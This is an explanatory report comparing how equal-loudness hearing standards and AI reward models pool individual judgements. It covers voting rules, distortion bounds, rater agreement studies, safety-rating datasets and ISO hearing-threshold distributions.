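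With only two outputs, the Borda count always agrees with the pooled majority of choices, but with three they can disagree. Suppose 60 people rank A first, B second and C last, while 40 rank B first, C second and A last, and everyone always chooses according to their ranking. A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with each of the other two. B wins 40 per cent against A and 100 per cent against C, for an average of 70 per cent. B gets the highest Borda score, although most people prefer A to B.

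A could also have the highest average value. If the 60 value the outputs A, B and C at 10, 1 and 0, and the 40 value them at 0, 2 and 1, the averages are 6, 1.4 and 0.4. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores can order outputs differently from their average values, even when most people prefer the output with the higher average in every pair.

The result also depends on which outputs the developer includes. If a model produces five slightly different versions of C, B's average win rate rises to 90 per cent, while A's stays at 60. Voting theorists call such near-duplicates clones, and language models produce many of them. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to outputs that resemble many others, but the developer has to decide how to measure similarity, since two answers with nearly the same wording may give opposite advice.

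Halpern and colleagues also point out that many developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the scores. This step can change the winner, even though it looks like cleaning noisy labels. It switches the method to the Copeland rule, which ranks outputs by how many head-to-head contests they win. In the example, A comes first because it beats both B and C.

Supporters of the Borda count think it is right to choose B, because nobody ranks B last, whereas 40 people rank A last. Critics reply that the rule favours bland answers over distinctive ones that many people love and others dislike. In the example, A has a higher average value than B, which supports the critics, but different values could put B ahead.

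Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count and average value give the same order when people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every output. This might be true if all the disagreement were ordinary noise. The condition fails for the seventy and the thirty. Their average preference is 0.5 units for B, so the seventy are 1.5 units from it on one side and the thirty are 3.5 units from it on the other.

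Real groups could be lopsided in this way. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college and sometimes mentions the Pell Grant, a US scheme for students from low-income families. Most users come from richer families and would rather read about something else. The information is a small nuisance to them, but it could decide whether a poorer student can afford college. A reward model trained on the pooled choices learns to score the information lower. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

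### How much average value can pooling lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, put limits on the loss. Their measure, distortion, is the best average value that a developer could achieve by knowing everyone's values, divided by the average value that the method actually achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 means no loss. They assume that each person's values lie between 0 and 1 and that each person follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with a constant β that sets how consistently people choose the output they value more:

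P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (value of A − value of B)))

The opening example fits this description if everybody gets zero value from the answer they like less. Dividing the values by 4 gives β = 4, with the seventy valuing A at 0.25 and the thirty valuing B at 1. The average value is 0.175 for A and 0.3 for B. The pooled fit ranks A first, although B's average value is about 1.71 times A's (0.3/0.175).

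The worst case depends on the quantity

D = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below D when there are many outputs. The Borda count, and therefore the pooled fit, has a distortion of at most D².

| β | Chance of choosing an output worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best possible guarantee (D) | Upper limit for the pooled fit (D²) |
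|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4 | 98% | 2.07 | 4.30 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The possible loss grows as people choose more consistently, because when everyone always chooses the output they value more, their choices don't show how much more they value it. A person who wavers between two outputs, by contrast, shows that the difference matters little to them.

The proof that no method can do better uses a minority with a strong preference. With β = 4, suppose that 9.4 per cent of people value one special output at 1 and everything else at 0. The others value the special output at 0 and everything else at 0.05. The minority's strong preference and the majority's weak one cancel out, so the pooled choices split 50–50 on every pair of outputs. The special output has about twice the average value of any other (0.094 against 0.045), but no amount of this data could distinguish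 it.

Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible worst-case guarantee. It looks for a random mix of outputs that no other mix would beat, on average, in pairwise comparisons. For a fixed list of outputs, voting theorists call this mix a maximal lottery. The method would not have helped in the opening example, though. A beats B in 51.7 per cent of pooled choices, so the best mix consists entirely of A.

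The usual pooled method can do much worse once the developer adds the penalty that keeps a model near its starting point. Gölz and colleagues construct a case in which raters mostly compare two outputs with a third that the starting model hardly ever produces. The fitted scores predict those frequent comparisons well but put the first two outputs in the wrong order. Because the penalty prevents the model from moving to the third output, training can only favour one of the first two, based on their misleading scores. The possible loss grows exponentially with β, while Nash learning keeps its guarantee of D.

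Gölz and colleagues apply the same analysis to Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes. Its top-ranked model could have a much lower average value to users than a lower-ranked model. They are also concerned that the leaderboard shows new and highly ranked models more often, because the possible loss has no limit under some ways of choosing which models to pair.

These are worst cases, and the losses in practice may be much smaller. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, tested pooling on a survey in which 3,369 people had rated four coffees. They simulated one comparison for each person in the training data and used other people's ratings to measure the loss. The higher-rated coffee always won the comparison, which makes β infinite, and the theory then sets no limit on the loss. Even so, the average distortion under Nash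 learning was only 1.28 in the worst-served of six overlapping groups, one of which was the whole sample.

Serving the four coffees equally often, without learning anything, gave a better figure of 1.12, and a method that used people's group membership reached 1.08. Pooling raised the average value for the whole sample but lowered it for several groups. The experiment probably understates what can go wrong with chatbots, because every mix had to stay fairly close to equal shares, which limited the losses, and because few people depend on a coffee the way a student might depend on advice about a grant.

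### Arrow's theorem and numerical scores

Voting theorists have looked for a rule without such problems since at least the eighteenth century. Conitzer and colleagues, who argue that AI developers should learn from this work, give an example with 23 voters and three options:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

The Borda count ranks them C, B, A. Instant runoff, which removes the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes, ranks them A, B, C. Ranked pairs starts with the head-to-head contests. A beats B by 12 votes to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8, so the majorities form a cycle. Ranked pairs drops the narrowest victory, A's over B, which leaves the ranking B, C, A. The same ballots therefore produce a different winner under each of the three rules. A maximal lottery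 would choose B 64 per cent of the time, A 27 per cent and C 9 per cent.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this difficulty is general. He asked for a rule that turns any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking and meets two further conditions:

- **Unanimity.** If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranking puts A above B.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The order of A and B in the group ranking depends only on how people rank A against B, not on what they think of C.

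Arrow showed that the only rules that satisfy all of this are dictatorships, in which the group ranking always follows one person's strict preferences. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that an acceptable rule for combining rankings has to give up some independence. There are many ways to do that, each with advantages and drawbacks, so choosing one means judging which drawbacks matter least.

Gârbacea accepts that Arrow's theorem does not carry over directly to reward models, because Arrow considered rankings of separate options, while a reward model learns a continuous score from probabilities. She uses the theorem only to motivate her broader view that pooling always imposes somebody's values.

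Arrow's theorem does not rule out the mean, because the mean uses information that rankings leave out: how much people care. If people could report their values in a common unit, the average would meet both of Arrow's conditions without a dictator. It would rank A and B using only people's values for A and B, and it would rank A above B if everyone valued A more.

The difficulty is then finding a common unit, because strict and generous raters use a scale differently. Somebody has to decide how to compare their ratings, for example by taking them at face value or by rescaling them so that every rater has the same average. The 4 units in the opening example rest on the assumption that people who care more also choose more consistently. Under that assumption, somebody with a weak but steady preference would look the same as somebody with a great deal at stake.

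A pooled Bradley–Terry fit also produces numbers, but it derives them from choices, which have no common unit. Arrow's problem therefore still applies, and the fit breaks the independence condition just as the Borda count does. In the earlier example with 60 and 40 people, B came first. If the 40 moved C from second place to last, A's average win rate would rise to 80 per cent and B's would stay at 70, so A would come first even though nobody had changed their mind about A and B.

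### Choosing a rule anyway

A developer who ships one model still has to use some rule to combine people's judgements. Fitting one set of scores to their choices is in practice a decision to use something close to the Borda count. Some developers can instead offer several models or adapt one to each user, but Conitzer and colleagues note that this isn't always possible, for example when a government adopts one system that affects all its citizens.

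No rule is neutral, but some suit a given task better than others. Reliability weighting is sensible when the question has a correct answer and raters make independent mistakes. It is a poor choice for questions of taste, where it can treat a minority as incompetent. The median suits ratings that people may try to manipulate, provided the developer accepts that strong feelings will not count. The mean is the natural choice for a developer who wants to maximise average benefit and has ratings that are comparable between people. When nearly everyone agrees, the rules mostly give the same result.

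Liu and colleagues argue that the main difficulty in statistical work on human feedback is deciding what to estimate, such as an average, a figure for one group, or a summary that holds up when some of the data are unreliable. A more elaborate statistical model does not settle that question.

Conitzer and colleagues propose making the rule for combining judgements an explicit step in training. Several people would rank the same outputs, the developer would combine their rankings with a published voting rule, and the reward model would learn from the result. Outsiders could then see the rule and object to it. Collecting several rankings would cost more than collecting a single judgement per comparison, as OpenAI mostly did for InstructGPT.

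Another option is to collect information that makes more rules possible. One comparison per person cannot distinguish a mild shared preference from a firm split, as in the earlier example of the 73 per cent. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that two comparisons per person can be enough to tell them apart, under certain assumptions about how preferences vary. The time a person takes to answer may also indicate how strongly they feel.

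A developer who chooses a good rule can still lose its benefits when the reward model generalises to new outputs. The proof that the pooled fit follows the Borda count assumes that each output's score can be set freely, but a real reward model calculates every score from shared parameters, much as the loudness formula ties all the contours together. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple reward model that adds up weighted features of an output can, unlike the Borda count, score one output above another that every rater prefers. This happens when the weights that best fit the other comparisons get this pair wrong.

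## Finding out what the average conceals

Combining judgements always discards information about the people who made them. An equal-loudness contour does not show how much individual listeners differ from it, and its shape may not match any one listener's curve. Pooled ratings can likewise hide how much individual raters differ from the pooled result and whether it matches any of them. To uncover these differences, a researcher has to examine each person's judgements separately, and often ask each person the same question again.

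### How far apart listeners are

Recent measurements support the rough figure of 5 dB used earlier for how much hearing thresholds vary. Rajala, Hakala and colleagues (2022), in *Hearing threshold, loudness, and annoyance of infrasonic versus non-infrasonic frequencies*, tested 19 people with normal hearing, aged 19 to 26. Below 20 Hz, where people can still hear a tone if it is strong enough, the standard deviation of their thresholds was 4.3 to 5.0 dB. Individual thresholds were up to 20 dB apart.

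If thresholds follow a bell-shaped curve with a standard deviation of 5 dB, the most and least sensitive people in a group of 19 will differ by about 18 dB on average, so a gap of 20 dB is close to what we would expect. Two people picked at random are usually much closer. Pedersen and Marquardt (2009), in *Individual differences in low-frequency noise perception*, write that two people with normal hearing can "easily" differ by 20 dB, but with this standard deviation only about one pair in 200 would differ by that much.

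These differences matter most for very low tones, because their loudness grows quickly with level. For a 4 Hz tone, Rajala and colleagues took 120.7 dB as the level for 20 phons and 127.4 dB for 60. An increase of 6.7 dB therefore turns a faint sound into a fairly loud one, whereas a 1,000 Hz tone needs 40 dB. As Moeller and Pedersen (2004) noted, a low sound that some people cannot hear may be loud to others. Many limits on low-frequency noise are close to the average threshold, and Rajala and colleagues argue that such limits should allow for the whole distribution.

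Some of the 5 dB comes from measurement error. If the errors are unrelated to people's true thresholds, then

(observed spread)² = (between-person spread)² + (within-person spread)²

Suppose a person's measured threshold typically varies by 2 dB from one test to the next. The between-person spread is then √(25 − 4), or 4.6 dB, so measurement error adds little to the observed spread of 5 dB. If the threshold varies by 4 dB, the between-person spread is only 3 dB. Testing the same people twice shows which amount of variation is closer to the truth.

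### Bumps in different places

People also differ in the shape of their curves. Pedersen and Marquardt looked for one such difference in the cochlea, the coiled, fluid-filled part of the inner ear. A small opening at its far end lets pressure equalise at the lowest frequencies, which makes the ear less sensitive to them. Near the frequency where this effect sets in, a resonance makes the ear more sensitive than expected in one narrow band of frequencies and less sensitive in another next to it.

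Researchers could measure the resonance without asking the listener anything. When a healthy ear receives two tones at once, it generates a faint third tone, which a microphone in the ear canal can pick up. A strong low tone periodically weakens this third tone. The experimenter adjusts the low tone's level until it weakens the third tone by a set amount, then repeats this with low tones of other frequencies. The levels required show how well each frequency gets through to the inner ear.

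The method worked in only five of the ten volunteers. All five had the resonance, which peaked at 45 Hz in one person and at 70 Hz in another. Each person's two ears were similar. The five then matched low tones for loudness against a 100 Hz tone, in steps of 5 Hz over most of the range, and Pedersen and Marquardt averaged four measurements for each person. Two people's loudness curves had a clear bump at about the frequency of the resonance. The other three had no clear bump, perhaps because the ear compensates for the resonance at the quieter levels of the loudness test.

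ISO's contours are smooth in this region. Pedersen and Marquardt suggest that earlier studies tested frequencies too far apart to reveal the bumps, and that averaging across the population could "obliterate" these individual features by cancelling one person's peak against another's dip. The smoothing across frequency in the 2003 fit would have flattened them further.

Five selected listeners are weak evidence, but two larger experiments also found individual bumps. In *The effect of the helicotrema on low-frequency loudness perception* (2016), 11 of 14 listeners had the resonance, and in six of them it matched in both ears and in the loudness curve. Three listeners' loudness curves clearly did not match their ear measurements. Jurado's earlier account of the work, *Behavioral estimates of human frequency selectivity at low frequencies* (2011), gives the individual curves. One listener's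 bump ran from about 40 to 100 Hz and another's from about 55 to 100 Hz.

Jurado reports that the ear measurement predicted the loudness curve to within 2 dB for 11 of the 14 listeners, but only after he tilted the predicted curves to make them steeper at low frequencies. For three listeners, he started the tilt at a higher frequency because the fit was better. Without any tilt, the prediction was within 2 dB for only six. The fit is therefore weaker evidence for the explanation than it looks, but the differences between the listeners' own curves do not depend on it.

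In *The detailed shapes of equal-loudness-level contours at low frequencies*, Jurado, Gallegos and colleagues (2017) tested 19 people at three loudness levels. At the two higher levels, individual contours had distinct bumps between about 40 and 100 Hz. The bumps followed a similar pattern at different levels for the same person but varied from person to person. Chance errors would not repeat across levels in this way, so the bumps are very probably real.

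Individual curves also stay consistent when researchers repeat the whole measurement. Shen, Zhang and Zhang (2018), in *Feasibility of interleaved Bayesian adaptive procedures in estimating the equal-loudness contour*, found excellent agreement between two runs for each of six untrained listeners.

Pedersen and Marquardt thought that such differences could help explain why some people complain of a low hum that others nearby cannot hear. The sensitive part of a person's curve might fall exactly at the hum's frequency. In *On the potential sources of a low-frequency sound percept*, Baumann, Voss and colleagues (2026) measured the hearing thresholds of 28 people who heard such sounds, in steps as small as 1 Hz around the frequency of each person's hum. They compared the results with a 23 dB normal range, which covered the middle 95 per cent of thresholds in a control group.

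The range contained 89 per cent of the complainants' thresholds, and these were above the normal curve about as often as below it. Peaks and dips in the thresholds were common, but people who heard no hum had them too. Two complainants were exceptionally sensitive at some frequency, so unusual sensitivity may explain the hum for a few people. Baumann and colleagues think the cause is often low-frequency tinnitus, which is hearing a sound with no external source. Large differences between people are real, but they don't account for every complaint they could in principle explain.

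### When an average fits nobody

The invented figures below show how far four listeners' contours lie above or below a standard contour, in decibels.

| | 45 Hz | 50 Hz | 55 Hz | 60 Hz | 65 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +6 | +3 | 0 | −3 | −6 |
| Ben | −6 | −3 | 0 | +3 | +6 |
| **Average of Ana and Ben** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Carla | +6 | +3 | 0 | +3 | +6 |
| Dan | −6 | −3 | 0 | −3 | −6 |
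| **Average of Carla and Dan** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ana and Ben's average matches the standard perfectly, but it describes neither of them. A 45 Hz hum must be 12 dB stronger for Ana than for Ben to sound equally loud to both. A laboratory that tested them only at 55 Hz would find no difference between them.

Publishing the spread at each frequency would show that people differ, but not how. The gap between Ana and Ben is 12, 6, 0, 6 and 12 dB across the five frequencies, and so is the gap between Carla and Dan. But Ana and Ben's curves slope in opposite directions, and Dan is more sensitive than Carla everywhere except at 55 Hz. Readers would need the individual curves to tell these cases apart.

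Psychologists studying learning faced this problem, and in 1952 Murray Sidman pointed out that a group's average curve need not have the same form as any individual's. Suppose four rats each switch abruptly from always failing a maze to always succeeding, one on trial 2 and the others on trials 4, 6 and 8. The group's success rate climbs from 25 to 50, 75 and 100 per cent on those trials, which looks like gradual learning even though each rat learned suddenly.

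William Estes added in 1956 that averaging does not always distort the shape of a curve. Straight lines, for example, average to a straight line, which is why averaging loudness matches in decibels works at levels well above the threshold. He also thought researchers could still use group curves to test a theory about individuals if they first worked out what group average the theory predicts. In the rat example, sudden learning on different trials and gradual learning by every rat would both produce a gradual rise in the average, so researchers cannot tell from the group curve which occurred.

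The same thing can happen with ratings. Suppose half of the raters add a point for every extra 100 words in an answer and the other half deduct a point. The average score then doesn't depend on length, so a reward model trained on these ratings would give length no weight, even though every rater cares about it. The modest average preference for longer answers in existing data could hide strong preferences in both directions.

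### Telling a split from guesswork

If half the raters favour answer A by 2 units on the Bradley–Terry scale and the other half favour B by as much, each rater chooses their favourite 88 per cent of the time. The pooled result is 50 per cent for A, the same as if nobody had a preference and everyone guessed.

Asking each rater the same question again distinguishes the two cases. A rater with a 2-unit preference gives the same answer twice with probability 0.88² + 0.12², or 79 per cent, while a rater who guesses does so 50 per cent of the time. The table also includes the case from the start of the report in which A won 73 per cent of the ratings.

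| Raters | A's share | Agreement with own earlier answer | Agreement with another rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Half favour A by 2 units, half favour B by 2 units | 50% | 79% | 50% |
| Everyone leans towards A | 73% | 61% | 61% |
| 73% always choose A, 27% always choose B | 73% | 100% | 61% |

Agreement between different raters cannot distinguish a split from guesswork, or a firm majority from a shared mild preference. The useful figure is how much more often people agree with themselves than with one another. For a single pair of answers,

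self-agreement − agreement with others = 2 × the variance of people's probabilities of choosing A

In the second row, the difference is 0.29, so the variance is 0.145 and the standard deviation is 0.38. This matches the example, since everyone's probability is either 0.88 or 0.12, and both are 0.38 from 0.5.

The test doesn't need many people. If 100 people each repeat the comparison once and all of them are guessing, the share who give the same answer twice has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and 79 per cent is almost six standard errors above 50. The test assumes that people don't remember their first answer or change their minds in between. The developer should reverse the order of the answers on the repeat, so that a preference for the first or second position is not mistaken for consistency.

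### What repeated ratings show

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, which had ten people judge pairs of answers again after three days, compared chatbot answers that used a person's stored personal information with answers that did not. The result under ordinary instructions looks like indifference. People preferred the personalised answer in 38.7 per cent of comparisons and the other in 41.9 per cent, and called the rest about the same.

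On the repeat, people favoured the same answer as before in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68 per cent. Random answers in the original proportions would have matched only about 40 per cent of the time, so guessing alone does not explain the near-tie. But the near-tie does not show that people disagreed with each other either, because each person judged answers to their own questions. Everyone might agree that personal information improves some answers and spoils others. To find out, several people would have needed to judge the same pairs.

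*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) measured both kinds of agreement. Raters judged how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, and later judged some pairs again in reverse order. They gave the same score in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for similarity of form and 19 for similarity of meaning. The average changes imply that no score changed by more than one point.

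Raters agreed with each other less about meaning than about form, although individual raters were at least as consistent about meaning. People may therefore have stable but different ideas of what makes two texts mean the same thing. This is only weak evidence, because there were just 24 repeats for each question.

An average rate of consistency can conceal differences between questions. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) ran two AI judges repeatedly on the same pairs of answers. Each reversed about 14 per cent of its verdicts on average, but the verdicts hardly ever changed on many of the 29 questions and were close to coin-flips on others. These numbers do not carry over to people, but a developer who repeats questions to human raters should also report the results for each question.

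How much people agree with one another varies just as widely:

- In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people scored 300 model responses, and the average correlation between two raters was 0.967. An average conceals very little about raters who agree this closely.
- *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) covered 14 studies in which people had coded texts, a related task. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the coders averaged 0.61 in the seven more reliable studies and 0.28 in the other seven.

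A high reliability figure may describe the average instead of the people. If r is the reliability of one rater's scores, the reliability of an average over k raters is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If r = 0.28, the average of 100 raters has a reliability of 0.97. A second panel of 100 would produce almost the same averages, even though individuals in either panel agree only weakly. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* reports 0.996 for its nine raters together, which corresponds to about 0.965 for one rater. The two figures are close here because these raters did agree with one another.

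### Safety ratings from 104 people

A developer also needs enough people to judge the same item. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, noted that most rating tasks used only three to five raters per conversation. If 40 per cent of people would call a chatbot's answer unsafe, a panel of three will be unanimous 28 per cent of the time, which makes the question look settled. In 35 per cent of panels, the majority will say "unsafe", although most people disagree.

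DICES was an early attempt to collect far more judgements per item. Its more detailed part has 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe or undesirable. Aroyo and colleagues recruited 123 raters in the United States across a range of ages and ethnic groups. Each rater answered 16 questions about every conversation, and a "yes" to any of them counted as a verdict of "unsafe". Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Of the remaining 104 raters' verdicts, just over 60 per cent were "safe", 33 per cent were "unsafe" and 6 per cent were "unsure".

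In-house safety experts labelled the same conversations and disagreed with the raters' majority in 34 per cent of cases. In 30 per cent, the expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe", while the reverse happened in 4 per cent. Random mistakes by individual raters are a poor explanation, because they would mostly cancel out in a majority vote among 104 people. The experts probably applied a stricter standard or recognised dangers that most of the raters missed.

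The ratings cannot show whether a disagreement is sincere or just noise, and Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that separating the two needs more work. Each rater judged each conversation only once, so we can't directly measure how often raters agree with themselves. But because every rater judged every conversation, a researcher can check whether the same people are strict in one conversation after another. If they are, their strictness is not chance, just as a bump in an equal-loudness curve is not chance if it reappears at several loudness levels.

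Comparisons between groups can depend on how the researcher measures agreement. Latino raters agreed with one another the most according to a standard reliability statistic, but White raters had the largest share choosing the most popular answer. The measures can differ because when a group calls nearly everything safe, a large share of its raters will choose the most popular answer, but much of that agreement would also occur by chance.

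### Disagreement that the question creates

If two answers are both good, raters who have to choose one may split evenly even though nobody objects to either. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people compared research ideas and could call a tie. Two people gave the same verdict in 44 per cent of comparisons but favoured opposite ideas in only 10 per cent. In the remaining 46 per cent, one person chose a winner and the other called a tie. If ties had not been allowed, some of these mild differences would have been recorded as opposite choices.

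In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) let people accept as many answers as they liked. Twenty Malaysians took part, with three assigned to each of 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. They marked each of three AI answers to a prompt as acceptable or not. For 85 prompts (79 per cent), two or more answers were each acceptable to at least two of the three raters. A method that keeps only the most widely accepted answer would discard other answers that most raters accepted.

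The 79 per cent is weaker evidence of consensus than it appears. The participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or 65 per cent. If they had accepted answers independently and at random at that rate, any given answer would have won a majority 72 per cent of the time, and about 80 per cent of prompts would have had two or more such answers. The headline figure therefore reflects how readily the participants accepted answers and does not show that they agreed about which ones to accept.

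Their written reasons are better evidence. On a prompt about solidarity with Gaza at work, all three raters accepted an answer with practical advice. Two also accepted an answer that weighed moral principle against career obligations, saying it offered realistic options. Chua and colleagues are also right about the effect of a forced choice. In 70 per cent of cases, a person accepted more than one answer to a prompt, so having to pick one would have made them state a preference between answers they found acceptable.

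### Error, ambiguity or values

Disagreement is error when one of the raters would change their answer after noticing something they had missed. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one person rated some images again after six months. Several scores fell because the person now noticed faults, such as a guide dog without the right equipment or a cane used wrongly. More raters or more careful checking would help, unless most people miss the same fault.

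Test items with an obvious answer can reveal careless raters. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* included pairs of identical responses, and raters chose the highest similarity score in 46 of 48 judgements of these pairs. A rater who regularly fails such items is probably not reading them.

When a question is ambiguous, people can disagree because they interpret it differently. Chua and colleagues give the example of the year of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia dates from 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. A rater who prefers "1957" and one who prefers "1963" may know the same history, and they would probably agree if the question named the country more precisely.

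Repeated ratings cannot detect a stable difference in interpretation, so Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing people about how they understand the criteria and testing statistically whether an item works differently in different groups. Sometimes one person switches between interpretations. In PRISM, the same rater gave 87 and then 54 to a chatbot's neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the reply could seem balanced one time and evasive another. In such cases they would improve the question, but for stable differences in values they favour methods that represent more than one view.

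People who understand a question in the same way and agree on the facts can still disagree because their values differ. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians by the Merdeka Center, a polling organisation, which asked whether to keep privileges for the Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous peoples) or to treat everyone equally regardless of race and religion. Forty-nine per cent chose the privileges and 48 per cent chose equal treatment, which is close to the split that guessing would produce.

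But 73 per cent of Malay respondents supported the privileges, while 65 per cent of respondents in East Malaysia supported equal treatment. If respondents had been guessing, both groups would have split about evenly. Breaking results down by group can therefore reveal a division without asking anyone twice, as long as the division follows a characteristic the researchers recorded. Being outvoted does not make one side mistaken, and neither more data nor clearer instructions would bring the two sides into agreement, just as they would not remove a difference between two people's ears.

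How people read may give another clue to what lies behind their ratings. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracked raters' reading as they compared two responses. Those who went back and forth between the responses at least twice were more likely to disagree with other raters, which the researchers took as a sign of indecision. Re-reading was more common among raters who agreed. But an indecisive rater may still have a view, because people may also hesitate when two things they value conflict.

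Many disagreements have more than one cause. Two people who disagree about whether a chatbot's medical answer is unsafe may have noticed different details, define "unsafe" differently, and differ on how much risk adults should be free to take. A developer can repeat the question, then make it more precise, then point out the relevant facts, and check how much disagreement remains after each step. Doing this for every rating would be expensive, but Ghafouri and colleagues note that even a small set of repeated items gives useful information.

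## Deciding between one standard, several, and individual ones

A standards body or developer that knows people differ can publish one average, publish the average with the distribution around it, set separate standards for groups, or fit a standard to each person. The amount of data each option needs is easiest to compare for hearing. Suppose hearing thresholds follow a bell-shaped curve with a standard deviation of 5 dB, one person's result varies by 2 dB between tests, and a laboratory wants each figure to have a standard error of 1 dB.

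| Option | Data needed | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| One average | 25 people | Comparing sounds or products on a common scale |
| Average with its distribution | About 46 people, to estimate the 10th percentile | Estimating how many people a sound or answer will affect |
| Separate averages for eight groups | 200 people | Serving people whose differences follow their group |
| Individual fits | Four tests of every person served | Adjusting a product to its user |

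Of the three options, only individual standards require more data with each new user. Fitting one usually takes more data for ratings of AI outputs than for loudness judgments, because one person's ratings vary more.

### Publishing the distribution

ISO already publishes a distribution for hearing thresholds. ISO's *Statistical distribution of hearing thresholds of otologically normal persons* (2012) covers the same healthy 18- to 25-year-olds as the equal-loudness contours, and ISO confirmed it as current in 2022. For tones below 10,000 Hz, the formula is

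threshold at a given percentile = average threshold + z × standard deviation

where z is the position of that percentile on a bell-shaped curve. At 1,000 Hz the average is 2.4 dB, the standard deviation is 4.29 dB and z for the 10th percentile is −1.282, which gives −3.1 dB. If a machine's whine reaches listeners at 2.4 dB, half of this population can hear it. An engineer has to reduce it by another 5.5 dB before only one person in ten can. At 31.5 Hz, where people differ most, the same improvement takes 8.3 dB.

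The standard covers only thresholds, so it doesn't show how much people differ in judging the loudness of sounds they can all hear. It also treats each frequency separately, so its percentile curves, like an average curve, may not match any one person's hearing.

Some reward models also predict a distribution of scores for each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues, who proved the link between pooled scores and the Borda count, proposed two versions. One predicts the distribution's mean and standard deviation, and the other predicts the probability that the score falls in each of several ranges. Training adjusts the distributions to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

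A developer can then rank answers by a low percentile instead of the mean. Suppose answer A has a mean score of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, while B has a mean of 6.5 and a standard deviation of 3. At the 10th percentile, A scores 4.7 and B scores 2.7, so A ranks first despite its lower mean. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that this kind of cautious scoring reduced vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

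If each rater makes only one comparison, a wide predicted distribution may reflect indecision instead of disagreement. Even an accurate distribution only shows how many people will dislike a chatbot's answer, not whether the current user is one of them.

### Separate standards for groups

ISO's *Statistical distribution of hearing thresholds related to age and gender* (2017) gives separate figures for men and women at each age from 18 to 80. The median loss of sensitivity since age 18, in decibels, is

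median loss = α × (age − 18)^β

where α and β depend on the frequency and on sex. For men at 4,000 Hz, α is 0.0034 and β is 2.325, so the median loss at age 60 is 20.2 dB. For women it is 15.3 dB. At 500 Hz the figures are 6.0 dB for men and 6.5 dB for women, so separate standards for the sexes would make little difference there. An engineer who designs a warning tone for a care home can use these figures to estimate whether residents will hear it, though not how loud it will seem.

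Hearing still varies among people of the same age and sex, and it varies more as they get older. ISO uses separate standard deviations for people above and below the median. For men with worse than median hearing at 4,000 Hz, the standard deviation is 4.7 dB at age 18 and about 18 dB at age 60, according to the corrected coefficients in ISO's 2024 amendment. A quarter of 60-year-old men have therefore lost at least 32 dB, 12 dB more than the median for their age. The age standard removes a large error for the typical older man but leaves large errors for many others.

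Developers can also group raters by their choices, without knowing their ages. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) tested this with 60 simulated raters, programmed in three equal groups to prefer concise, detailed or technical answers. A single reward model for all the raters predicted 46.9 per cent of choices correctly, which is worse than guessing. The researchers then sorted the raters into three clusters, based on the wording and length of the answers they had preferred, and trained a reward model for each. Accuracy rose to 67.9 per cent, and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups narrowed from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

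The experiment shows that separate models can help when distinct groups exist, but the researchers built those groups into the experiment, and real preferences may not form clusters. The paper describes one group as a majority and the others as minorities, although all three were the same size, so the results cannot show a majority outvoting a minority. The narrower gap is also uncertain because the test set had only about 80 comparisons per group, which gives each group's accuracy a standard error of 5 to 6 points. The rise in overall accuracy, however, is too large to be chance.

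A developer who wants a single model can still take the groups into account when training it. MaxMin-RLHF, a method from 2024, fits a reward model to each group and then trains the language model to raise the score of whichever group is worst off. In the earlier example, seventy people value answer A at 1, thirty value answer B at 4, and neither group gets any value from the other answer. Always giving one answer leaves one group with nothing. The worst-off group does best if the model gives A 80 per cent of the time and B the rest, which gives both groups an average of 0.8. The overall average is then also 0.8, compared with 1.2 for always giving B.

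Group size does not affect this result, so three people with a strong preference would have as much influence as thirty. The result also depends on where zero is set on each group's scale. Adding 1 to both scores from the group of thirty changes none of their predicted choices, but it makes always giving A the best policy. A developer who wants to protect the worst-off group therefore has to decide what counts as zero for each group, such as the group's score for the original model's answers.

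### Individual hearing-aid fitting

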